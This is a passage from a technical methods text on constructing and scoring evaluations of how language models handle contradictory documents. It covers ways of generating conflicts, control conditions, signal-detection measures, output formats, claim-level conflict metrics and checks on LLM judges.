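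### Ways to write the contrary

The methods range from simple substitution, which the tester controls completely, to real documents, which nobody designed as a test.

The entity swap is the oldest of the common methods. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a program to find the name that answers a question and replace every mention of it in a passage with another name. For example, the altered passage might say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. The method takes little work, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But the passage stays consistent with itself because every mention changes, so it contradicts only the model's memory. The tester has to supply the original passage as well to create an inter-context conflict.

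Swaps also produce awkward text. Human graders found 84% of the swapped answers grammatical when the new name was of the same type and came from the same dataset, compared with 98% of the originals. According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), damaged grammar alone can lower a model's performance. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reports that models kept their own answers when a swap contradicted them, but readily accepted a false answer when a language model had written a coherent passage to support it. A test built only from swaps would have overstated those models' tendency to keep their own answers.

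A rule table, as in the tax study, gives just as much control and produces proper sentences. It also means that the generating model, GPT-5-nano, doesn't write the contradictions, which matters because it and two of the tested models come from OpenAI. But the table covers only the facts the tester thought of in advance, and its sentences are much alike. They also contradict each other as direct opposites, which real taxpayers' statements rarely do.

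Model-written evidence is more varied and fluent, and it can include contradictions that take a calculation to detect. Li, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 draw a conclusion from several premises of a problem, alter the conclusion and insert it in the problem. In one result, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, but another sentence gives the amount as 182 yards. The contradiction appears only when the reader works out that a quarter is 91 yards. However, someone has to check every item, since the model may write something that differs from the original without contradicting it. A model may also have an advantage on contradictions it wrote itself. GPT-4 wrote those in ContraDoc and then scored best of the four models tested on them. It may just have been the strongest model, but a tester can avoid the doubt by leaving the generating model out of the comparison.

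LegalWiz automates the whole process, including writing the documents. One software agent writes a legal document for an invented company. It then follows three prompts, which tell it to pick a specific, factual sentence, write a direct contradiction of it, and blend the contradiction into the document. The last two prompts forbid words such as "however" and "may", which could signal or soften the conflict. A second agent searches the documents for contradictions so that people can review them, and a third assesses whether outside evidence could settle each one. The system can produce documents on any subject without exposing confidential files, and it can place a contradiction within one document or across two.

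It also reduces control somewhat, because the blending prompt lets the model rewrite the whole document. Unintended conflicts sometimes appeared, especially in dates. Reviewers rated the documents 4.2 out of 5 for fluency but only 3.5 for legitimacy, so the text read smoothly but didn't quite pass for genuine legal writing.

Naturally occurring conflicts are the most realistic. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) started from warning tags that Wikipedia editors attach to inconsistent articles. They checked each tag, extracted the two conflicting passages and wrote questions whose answers depend on which passage the reader uses. In one pair, the first passage says that two monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and the other says three. Another pair gives conflicting figures for the survivors of the *Lusitania*, but the reader has to subtract 1,195 from 1,959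 to see the conflict. Conflicts that need this kind of reasoning make up 36% of the dataset.

Each Wikipedia contradiction tag took about half an hour to annotate, and only 130 of the 261 tags were valid, yielding 253 test items. Many of the contradictions that editors had flagged either did not hold up or may have been fixed by a later edit. The tester also can't choose a contradiction's topic, its type or the distance between its two sides.

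### Checking synthetic results against real conflicts

Most evidence on contradictory rules comes from artificial cases. Sami and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 46 studies on conflicts in regulatory documents, in which 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic. Their own test pairs are synthetic too, so they also ran their system on unaltered policies and confirmed five real contradictions by hand.

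The five are less tidy than the planted ones. Two university policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. One regulation requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, yet guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed. In a US defence department manual, one volume ranks a re-employment list above the hiring preference for military spouses, while another requires managers to select a spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates. Four of the five are between separate documents. The sample is small, and it is biased because it contains only contradictions that the system could find.

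Artificial conflicts can also change an experiment's results. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) first asked models questions without any documents. They kept the questions the models got wrong, then supplied genuine passages containing the right answers. Across six question sets, Llama 2 7B repeated its original wrong answer 1.6% of the time on average, and Mixtral 8x7B did so 2.2% of the time. Longpre and colleagues, who used swapped entities, had seen models return to their original answers up to 20% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another.

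Differences in the models and questions also contribute to the gap. Longpre and colleagues tested older models that they had trained for the task, on questions those models had answered correctly. A model may well give up a wrong guess about Tesla's illness more easily than the fact that the US fought Germany. With the real documents, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it happened to appear somewhere in the passage. Entity swaps can't reveal this failure because they delete every mention of the original answer.

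Both studies examine context-memory conflicts in models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence of how current models handle two conflicting documents. They still give a reason to run a small natural set alongside the synthetic one. At the pace of Hou and colleagues, 30 natural items would take about two working days. If a model does well on the synthetic set but badly on the natural one, the tester should doubt the synthetic score.

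### Controls

A contradiction variant differs from its clean input in several ways at once. It is longer, it mentions one subject twice and it may contain a negation. Extra versions of the same case can show which difference the model reacted to. For Alice's file, they could look like this:

| Version | Change to the clean file | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | None | $6,621 |
| Fact removed | Alice's income has no amount | null |
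| Harmless sentence | Add "Alice and Bob own a blue car" | $6,621 |
| Consistent restatement | Add "Alice and Bob do not file jointly in 2017" | $6,621 |
| Contradiction | Add "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" | null |
| Swapped order | Exchange the two filing sentences | null |

The clean copy gives a baseline for every other version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 16.5% of the clean tax cases, so the contradiction probably didn't cause some of its abstentions on the contradictory ones. False flags can also be common. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o flagged 28% to 30% of the ContraDoc documents without a planted contradiction.

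A natural conflict has no clean original, but each passage can serve as a clean input on its own. When Hou and colleagues supplied one passage at a time, five models from 2023 and 2024 answered 83% to 98% of the questions correctly. When given both passages and an ordinary prompt, the models answered at most about 10% fully correctly, which required presenting both sides as conflicting. Because the models could handle each passage on its own, the difficulty came from combining them.

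The harmless sentence should match the contradictory one in length and position. If the model abstains equally often on both, it is reacting to the extra text. The consistent restatement is a harder control because it shares the contradiction's subject and most of its words. A model that relies on finding "not" near a repeated phrase will wrongly flag the restatement as a contradiction.

Longpre and colleagues ran a version of this control in 2021 by replacing a name with an alias, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". The meaning stayed the same, but their model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were correct and failed only because the scoring required an exact match, so running the control before the real test can also reveal scoring problems.

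Rejected variants can provide restatements without extra writing. The pair that the tax study discarded, "does not file jointly" and "files separately", suits this control. Li, Raheja and Kumar reused their rejected variants in this way, adding altered documents to the clean set when both annotators found no contradiction.

Swapping the order of the contradictory statements tests for position bias. Li, Li and colleagues inserted contradictory premises at random places so that models couldn't rely on position. This evens out the bias across a large test, but running every item in both orders also shows whether the order changes the answer to each item.

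The last control is to keep the labels around the supplied text constant. Many systems put a word such as "Reference:" or "Note:" before each document. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether that word matters. They took 500 multiple-choice questions, added a sentence asserting a wrong answer to each and changed only the label in front of the sentence. GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the sentence. With it, the model chose the asserted wrong answer this often:

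| Label | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% |
| No label | 72.4% |
| "Evidence:" | 71.6% |
| "Example:" | 11.4% |

The gap between the most and least effective labels was 56 to 84 percentage points across the four models tested. Even the invented word "Zorple:" had an effect on Llama 3 8B, which adopted the wrong answer 88.4% of the time after it, more than after any other label, compared with 73.4% without a label.

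The effect should be smaller in most document tests. When Zhu and colleagues put the wrong answer in a short passage instead of a bare assertion, the gap between "Reference:" and "Example:" fell to 16 points. On arithmetic problems that the model had to work out itself, it almost never adopted the wrong answer. The study did not test two supplied documents that contradicted each other. But 16 points is enough to distort a comparison, for example if the original policy is labeled "Reference:" and the contradictory one "Note:". Both documents should have the same label, and the tester should publish the label's exact wording with the results.

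## Making the test inputs unlike the training data

The variants of Alice's file all rest on US federal tax law, which surely appears many times in the training data of large models. A model that flags the contradictions may be comparing the two filing sentences, but it may also be drawing on training text about US returns, where a couple has one filing status a year and many guides explain how to choose it. Good results on these files are therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle, for example, shipping permits in a small country, where it has no such background.

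Testing only on shipping permits has a different problem, because unfamiliar material makes models less accurate even without a contradiction. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions for each of 100 short documents, mostly from Wikipedia, and made ten copies of each document with invented names, dates and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, each model's accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points.

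Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynthWorlds* that when a model fails on invented material, the reasoning may be too hard for it, or it may lack background knowledge that it usually relies on. A contradiction in the material adds a third possible cause, so a tester has to vary familiarity and contradiction separately.

### The two-by-two design

The smallest design that does this has four cells. Ostrevia is an invented country.

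| | Clean | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Alice and Bob file separately under US tax law | The same file also says that they file jointly |
| Unfamiliar | Oren and Talis submit single returns under Ostrevian tax law | The same file also says that they submit a paired return |

The two Ostrevian files have to include the text of the tax code, since it can't be in any model's training data. The US files should then include the matching US provisions, or the rows will also differ in length and in how much law the model has to process.

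Suppose a model produces the following results. All the figures are invented.

| | Flags on contradictory inputs | Flags on clean inputs | Gap | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.6 |

The last column, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory. It measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, separately from how willing they are to say "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the formulas:

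$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-flag rate and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the familiar row, $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.64, so $d'$ is about 1.9. For the unfamiliar row, $d'$ is −0.25 + 0.84, or about 0.6. The criterion $c$, which measures reluctance to flag, falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The model is therefore a little readier to flag in the unfamiliar row, so caution can't explain its lower detection rate there.

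On unfamiliar files, the model's detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the share of clean inputs it flags rises from 5% to 20%. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence of a contradiction, so the detection rate alone greatly understates the loss.

The detection rate can also stay the same when a model gets worse at telling contradictory inputs from clean ones. If it stayed at 60% while false flags rose from 5% to 40%, $d'$ would drop from 1.9 to 0.5. The rate can also fall when that ability hasn't changed. A model that flags 40% of contradictory inputs and 1.6% of clean ones still has a $d'$ of 1.9 and only flags inputs less readily. Because the gap between the two rates still shrinks from 55 points to 38, reports should include both $d'$ and the gap.

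Real models show the same problem. *LogiConBench* gave 14 models short sets of logical statements, each with a truth value attached, and asked whether the values led to a contradiction. With two statements and no worked examples, GPT-5 got 91.7% of the inconsistent sets and 88.4% of the consistent sets right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 94.6% of the inconsistent sets right but only 11.1% of the consistent ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku erred the other way on five-statement sets, getting 95.1% of the consistent ones right and 2.4% of the inconsistent ones. As *GeoContext* (2026) notes about a similar test with location claims, a model that always answers "no" makes no errors on one of the two kinds of case.

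If a model never flags a clean input, $z(0)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of inputs, so 0 flags in 50 becomes about 1%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about who is an AI. The margin of error depends on sample size. With 100 independent inputs in each cell, the 35-point difference between the two invented gaps has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With 25 in each cell, the margin is about 33 points, so the same difference would barely be distinguishable from zero.

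### Ways to add distance and what else they change

The simplest way to make a test input unlike the training data is to use a value that a real document is unlikely to contain. This also changes how believable one side of the conflict is. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the effect in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They altered the answer in a supplied document, for example by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10, and recorded whether the model adopted the altered answer. Models did so less often the further the altered value was from their own answer.

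GPT-4o answered 20 mg when asked, without a document, for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. It accepted the correct figure of 30 mg from the original document and a false 45 mg from an altered one, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Similarly, the model accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

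These were context-memory conflicts in old models, but they suggest how an implausible value could spoil an inter-context test. If one page gives 30 mg and another gives 300 mg, a model may reject the second figure as implausible without comparing the pages, and its answer will look like good conflict handling. To avoid this, the tester can first supply each page alone and keep only pairs in which the model accepts both values about equally often.

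Implausible content matters less if the task is pure logic. *LogiConBench* included a task in which models had to list every consistent combination of truth values for a set of statements. The results were similar whether the statements agreed with common sense or contradicted it, because the models mostly translated them into symbols.

Invented names leave the model less background knowledge to draw on, but careless renaming creates unintended contradictions. Gu and colleagues kept related names consistent, so when Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules that also kept numbers consistent and events in order. If fourteen casualties consist of nine injured and five dead, the invented figures must also add up. They also softened descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter", which could identify the real person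 behind the new name. An AI agent drafted the questions, answers and rules, and people spent about 200 hours checking them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes.

Replacing only some of the names accidentally creates a context-memory conflict, because a real person is given an invented birthplace or employer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was lowest (91.9%) when 80% of the names and values were invented, and rose to 92.3% when all of them were. Five of the other six models also improved slightly, and one didn't change. These differences are all under one point, so they are weak evidence, but full replacement is still the safer choice.

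Changing names and changing numbers also affect models differently. On questions whose correct answer stayed the same, changing only the names lowered OLMo 3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while changing only the numbers and dates had no clear effect. For Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, new numbers and dates lowered the score by 4.5 points, and new names had no clear effect. A tester who changes only one of the two could therefore miss a model's weakness.

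Laws raise the same issue as partly renamed documents. An altered copy of a real law, such as the US privacy law HIPAA or the EU's GDPR, contradicts the model's memory wherever the text has changed. A wholly invented law avoids this only if its terms are also new. If the Ostrevian code uses the word "dependent", a model may apply the US tests of age and residency without being told to.

An unusual format, such as a form, a table or a list of coded entries, can change the length of the input and the distance between the two statements. Length matters even when the conflict stays the same. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for the document's false one in 38% of cases, down from 58%. A format may also be hard for the model to read. On *LogiConBench*, rewriting stiff, template-based sentences in more natural English hardly affected large models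 but clearly hurt small ones. It helps to keep the two statements the same distance apart in every format and to ask a simple lookup question first. If the model can't find Alice's income in the new layout, its failure to mention her filing status is weak evidence of how it handles contradictions.

Testing a model in another language also measures how well it understands and writes that language. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn structured data into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*). An LLM judge rated how faithful each text was to the data, from 1 to 5. The small models' average fell from 4.70 in English to 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, partly because they wrote in the wrong language or copied the data unchanged. The large models'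 average fell only from 4.97 to 4.85.

Grading also becomes less reliable. Only a quarter of the texts were in Upper Sorbian, but they made up 80% of those that one judge scored 1 and another scored 5. None of the human annotators spoke the language. If the two conflicting statements are in different languages, the model may also favour one language over the other, a problem that comes up again with report-style writing.

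### Rule systems whose training examples were all consistent

A test can also keep the subject and vocabulary the same and make only the contradiction new. The clearest attempt is *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, December 2025), which used small logic puzzles built on one template. In the basic version, Anne is green or blue. Anyone green is cold, anyone blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young and anyone young is nice. The model has to mark four statements, such as "Anne is nice", as true or false. The contradictory version adds that Anne is either not cold or not nice, although the rules imply that she is both cold and nice.

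The researchers tested BERT-base, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B. They split 100 groups of puzzles into 80 for training and 20 for testing. The last column below shows the score for always answering "true".

| Puzzles | Correct answers | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | All true | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant rule removed | All true | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
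| Essential rule removed | Some false | 29.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% if one conclusion in four still follows |
| Several rules reworded, same meaning | All true | 100% | 64.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Contradiction added | All false | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bao and colleagues call the zero "logic inertia", meaning that a model continues a familiar chain of deduction even though its premises have become inconsistent. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, because the correct answer is always "true" in the consistent puzzles and always "false" in the contradictory ones. If the models trained only on consistent puzzles, they never saw a case where "false" was right, and they could have scored 100% on those puzzles by always answering "true". Qwen2 did not answer "true" every time, since it failed a third of the reworded puzzles. But the experiment can't separate inertia in reasoning from a tendency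 to answer "true".

The choice of "false" as the correct answer is also debatable. Bao and colleagues reason that a careful system would withhold all conclusions once it finds a contradiction. But withholding the conclusion that Anne is rough is different from denying it, and the models could only answer "true" or "false". The result would be easier to interpret if the consistent puzzles included some false statements, so that always answering "true" failed there too, and if the model had a third option for contradictory premises.

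All three models are tiny by current standards, and Bao and colleagues' only evidence about large ones is a single puzzle. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got it wrong according to the answer key. But as the paper explains the puzzle, no rule leads to Anne being young, so the premises are consistent and the example can't show that large models miss contradictions. The answer key is also mistaken in standard logic. It treats whether Anne is young as undetermined, but she is cold and rough, so she can't be nice, and because every young person is nice, she can't be young either.

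Better evidence is mixed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models and found that those tuned to follow instructions, even with 24 to 27 billion parameters, almost never recognised inconsistent premises and usually answered anyway. Models tuned for reasoning also did poorly at this. On *LogiConBench*, however, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek R1 mostly judged 80% to 95% of the sets correctly when asked directly about contradictions. So the zero result does not apply to strong models told to look for a contradiction. A weaker form of the failure could still affect them when they are only asked for an answer, as the tax study found.

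### Counterfactual data and the choice of judge

The study with Upper Sorbian mainly tested whether models reproduce data less faithfully when it contradicts their memory. Kochelka and colleagues started with facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other entities of the same type, and fictional versions by inserting invented ones. The models then had to write each version as sentences.

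The effect was tiny. On the 912 items that existed in all three versions, the judge Kimi K3 scored the counterfactual texts 0.049 points below the factual ones on a five-point scale, and the fictional texts 0.030 below. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored the same counterfactual texts 0.177 points below the factual ones, a gap more than three times as large.

Kimi is the more reliable of the two judges. On 108 texts not used to adjust the judge's instructions, its agreement with human scores was 0.711 (a weighted version of Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek. But Kimi is biased too. It scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than the human annotators did, and counterfactual texts only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the effect under study, so the true penalty may be zero.

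If the judge in a two-by-two test is stricter with unfamiliar text, its strictness will also look like a weakness in the model. A tester should compare the judge with human graders in each of the four cells, because good overall agreement can hide a bias in one of them.

The small effect doesn't prove that models handle unbelievable data well in general. Many of the facts were obscure, and a false statement can't conflict with a fact the model never learned. When the researchers asked the models to classify inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, with chance at about 33%. The models also only had to restate the data, not draw conclusions from it. Clear conflicts did occasionally cause errors. For example, when given 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

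### Estimating distance when the training data is secret

All these methods are limited mainly because testers can't check an input against a closed model's training data, so they have to estimate from indirect signs how much it differs from that data.

Recent publication is one sign that a test input is unlike the training data. The news questions in *ClashEval* came from articles published in March 2024, and without those articles the six models answered only 6% to 11% of the questions correctly, whereas Claude Opus could answer 72% of the questions about Olympic records from memory. But the news articles are now more than two years old, and newer models have probably trained on some of them. A recent article also tends to mention well-known people and follow the usual style of news writing, so it may resemble the training data in everything but its facts.

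Inventing the content better guarantees that the facts are new to the model, at least until someone publishes the test. Gu et al. and Tighidet et al. can both generate new versions automatically from a stored structure, so a tester can keep the current version private. However, the format, such as an encyclopedia article, is still familiar to the model.

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without the documents. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but Gu and colleagues cite an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of over 26% for Llama 3.3 70B without any text. On invented material, closed-book accuracy should be close to zero, or close to 50% for yes-or-no questions. A higher score suggests that the test has leaked into the training data or that the answers are easy to guess.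 A low score shows only that the model can't answer the questions without the documents. Its training data may still have included the same type of document and the usual rules.

Perplexity under an open model can help with wording, but it can be misleading for contradictory inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that language models assign much higher probability to repetitive text. A contradictory sentence usually repeats most of the words in the sentence it contradicts, so the contradictory file may have lower perplexity than the clean one. Inputs further from the training data also aren't always harder. In the same study, perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet a classifier trained on the film reviews was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) than on the film reviews (93.8%).

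Even public training data doesn't provide a simple measure of familiarity. Tighidet and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 3 and counted how often the names in each document appeared there. They found no clear relationship between these counts and the loss of accuracy when the names changed (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero). If familiarity depended only on frequency, accuracy should have fallen most on documents with common names.

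Since each sign can mislead, it makes sense to record several for every item: the date of the source, which parts are invented and each model's closed-book result. The tester can then report that performance fell on material that was less familiar by those measures. To claim that the material was absent from training, the tester would need to be able to search the training set.

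## Running the test and scoring the answers

The output format determines what a tester can observe, so the tester chooses it before scoring anything. A script can easily grade the tax study's number-or-null answers, but they don't show the model's reasoning. When GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for Alice's contradictory file, a tester couldn't tell from that number whether the model had missed the second filing sentence or had noticed it and dismissed it as a slip.

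A bare number field may also lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, got 29.7% and 17.9% of the clean cases right, while the other four models got 89% to 97%. Sadowski and Chudziak suspect that the format left these two little room to do the arithmetic.

The tester also has to decide in advance how to count zeros and unreadable replies. A tax bill of $0 can be correct, but Qwen3.7-Plus also returned $0 for 47% of the files with a missing fact. Sadowski and Chudziak counted every zero as an answer and every unreadable reply as an abstention. The second rule rewards a model for producing unreadable replies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) is stricter and counts them as errors.

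Free text lets a model hedge, ask a question or give a conditional answer, but a person or an LLM judge has to grade it. It suits output that people will read, while a number-or-null format suits output that goes to another program. If the tester can choose the format, a useful compromise is one field for the answer and another for a coded reason.

Shah and colleagues showed what the extra field can reveal by asking models to check answers that cited an outdated technical standard. The models received summaries of the old and new standards, along with a faulty record that listed the old one as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23 of 24 such answers without comment. When the researchers added "record conflict" to the list of reasons it could give, it reported a conflict in 14 cases and passed only 10 without comment. The original format had therefore hidden much of what this model could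 report. The other three models rarely gave the new reason. Gemma 4 26B gave it three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude Opus 4.5 never.

How the prompt presents such an option also matters. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 150 claims with evidence on both sides. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". Even when the prompt explained when to use "conflicting" and gave three examples, the models chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims. When the prompt only named the four labels, they did so for 59% to 64%. A score for conflict handling is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

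### Four rates and how a bad model can pass each one

| Rate | Fraction | How a bad model can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | Contradiction variants on which the model declines to answer ÷ all contradiction variants | Decline everything: 100% |
| Answer preservation (lower is better) | Contradiction variants on which the model returns the clean answer, within the tolerance ÷ all contradiction variants | Get the arithmetic wrong every time: about 0% |
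| Detection rate | Contradictory inputs that the model flags as contradictory ÷ all contradictory inputs | Flag everything: 100% |
| False-flag rate (lower is better) | Clean inputs that the model flags as contradictory ÷ all clean inputs | Flag nothing: 0% |

Of the six models in the tax study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest answer preservation, 7.4%, and the highest abstention rate on contradictions, 43.2%. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute its abstentions to general uncertainty, because it seldom reached the clean answer even on clean files and its errors were about the same size on clean and contradictory files.

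Answer preservation has a second weakness, which affects accurate models too. A model that silently selects one side of the contradiction adds to the score only if it selects the original sentence. Suppose Alice's tax would be $4,400 on a joint return. A model that uses the original sentence returns $6,621, and the script counts the answer as preserved. A model that uses the added sentence returns $4,400, which is outside the 10% tolerance, so the script counts neither preservation nor abstention.

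The size of this gap can be estimated roughly from the published rates. For the four accurate models, between 19% and 32% of the contradictory files produced neither a null nor the clean answer. The same models missed the right answer on only 3% to 11% of the clean files, so ordinary mistakes probably explain less than half of the remainder. Many of the other answers may come from the added sentence, but the rates alone can't confirm it. A tester who has recorded the correct answer under each statement can count both kinds:

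$$\text{silent selection rate} = \frac{\text{answers matching the original statement} + \text{answers matching the added one}}{\text{all contradiction variants}}$$

This works when answers must be numbers only, because a number can't mention the conflict. If answers are free text, the tester should first remove those that mention both sides.

The detection score needs a similar refinement, because a model can flag a contradictory file for an unrelated reason. In another part of their study, Shah and colleagues gave the models answers that correctly cited the current standard. Without any record to consult, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported problems in about 22 of 48 such answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 19, but neither called the standard outdated. If any reported problem counted as a flag, their false-flag rates would be 46% and 40% instead of zero.

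To check that a flag refers to the right contradiction, the tester can ask for the sentences that conflict. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* defines three scores for this. A hit means that the model's list includes every sentence in the answer key. Recall is the share of the key's sentences that the model lists, and precision is the share of the listed sentences that are in the key. The hit rate over all contradictory documents then splits into two parts:

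$$\text{hit rate} = \text{detection rate} \times \text{hit rate among flagged documents}$$

A model that flags 80% of the documents and finds the right sentences in half of those has a hit rate of 40%. Precision is also necessary because a model could get a hit by listing every sentence in the document. For a 38-sentence document with one altered sentence, that answer would have a precision of 2.6%.

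Models don't always copy sentences exactly, so the researchers accepted near matches based on shared words. But contradictory sentences often share most of their words, so a loose match could confuse "file jointly" with "file separately". Numbering the sentences avoids this problem.

### Scoring longer text claim by claim

A report can handle one conflict well and hide another, so a single verdict on the whole text loses information. The metric in *ConflictScore* (June 2026) works on individual claims instead:

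1. A language model splits the response into separate factual claims.
2. A model compares each claim with each source document and labels the document "supports", "contradicts" or "irrelevant". A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as support.
3. A script calculates two scores from the labels. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

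If $s_i$ documents support claim $i$ and $c_i$ contradict it, the scores for a response with $n$ claims are

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of contested claims}}{n}, \qquad \text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{s_i + c_i}$$

CS-C is the share of claims that are contested, and CS-R is the average share of contradicting documents. Lower is better for both. Older metrics usually pool the documents and count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so they miss contradictions in the other documents.

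Suppose a due-diligence report makes three claims about a company, and the buyer has four documents:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Contested | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has 240 employees | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| It owns its factory | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| It dates from 1998 | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |

CS-C is 2/3, or 0.67. CS-R is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0)/3, or 0.25.

If the writer deletes the first two claims, only the founding date remains and both scores fall to zero, the best possible result. But the buyer no longer learns anything about the workforce or who owns the factory, or that the documents disagree. The metric measures overconfidence only in what a response contains, so it can't detect omissions. It needs a second score that counts how many of the planted conflicts the response discloses, because a writer can't improve that score by leaving things out.

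Honest wording can even raise the scores. "Three documents give 240 employees and one gives 310" counts as supported by all four documents if it stays a single claim. If the first step splits it into a claim of 240 and a claim of 310, both are contested. The researchers acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest merging related statements before scoring. A tester should at least read a sample of the extracted claims.

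The metric also gives each document only one label per claim. Alice's contradictory file is a single document, so no claim about her filing status can be contested unless the tester first splits the file into passages. If no document addresses a claim, the formula for CS-R gives 0/0. The metric weights all documents equally, so three copies of one press release count as three supporting documents.

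For validation, the researchers combined five existing datasets into 2,293 items, each a claim with a set of documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labelling model, the method decided whether a claim was contested with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.90, which combine into an F1 score of 0.94. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well. The test supplied the claims and checked only this yes-or-no decision, so it didn't cover the splitting step or whether CS-C and CS-R match a reader's view of how well a report handles conflict.

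Many of the items without a conflict were also easy. In four of the datasets, each of these items consisted of a claim, a document that supported it and two random documents about other questions. The fifth dataset uses real web pages on controversial questions and has only 79 items without a conflict. On those, accuracy was 84% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 71% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are probably a better guide to false alarms in tests on real documents than the overall score.

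The researchers then examined 50 of the errors, about a third of the total. In 28, the reference label was wrong, for example because it was out of date. Another 11 involved documents that argued both ways, such as an article that says cats can read human emotions and later denies it. The labelling model drew a wrong inference in six cases and confused two people or things in five. The method may therefore be somewhat more accurate than its score suggests. But the researchers checked only cases where the prediction and the reference label disagreed, so they may have missed some where both were wrong in the same way.

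The cost grows quickly, because every claim needs a comparison with every document. A report with 40 claims and 10 sources takes 400 comparisons.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Any score from an LLM judge needs a comparison with human graders. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) is a good example of how to report one. Three people graded answers from four models, and the paper gives the judge's agreement with them separately for each model. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 90% to 93% of the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the four models tested, so the breakdown helps show whether it favoured its own answers. It scored them 2.0 points higher than the human graders did, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points higher for the other models' answers. That gap is too small to prove a bias.

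High agreement can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected an answer that people had accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people had rejected in only 0.9%. It therefore gave GPT-4o a score of 62%, while people gave it 72%.

If the tester knows both error rates, a formula can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

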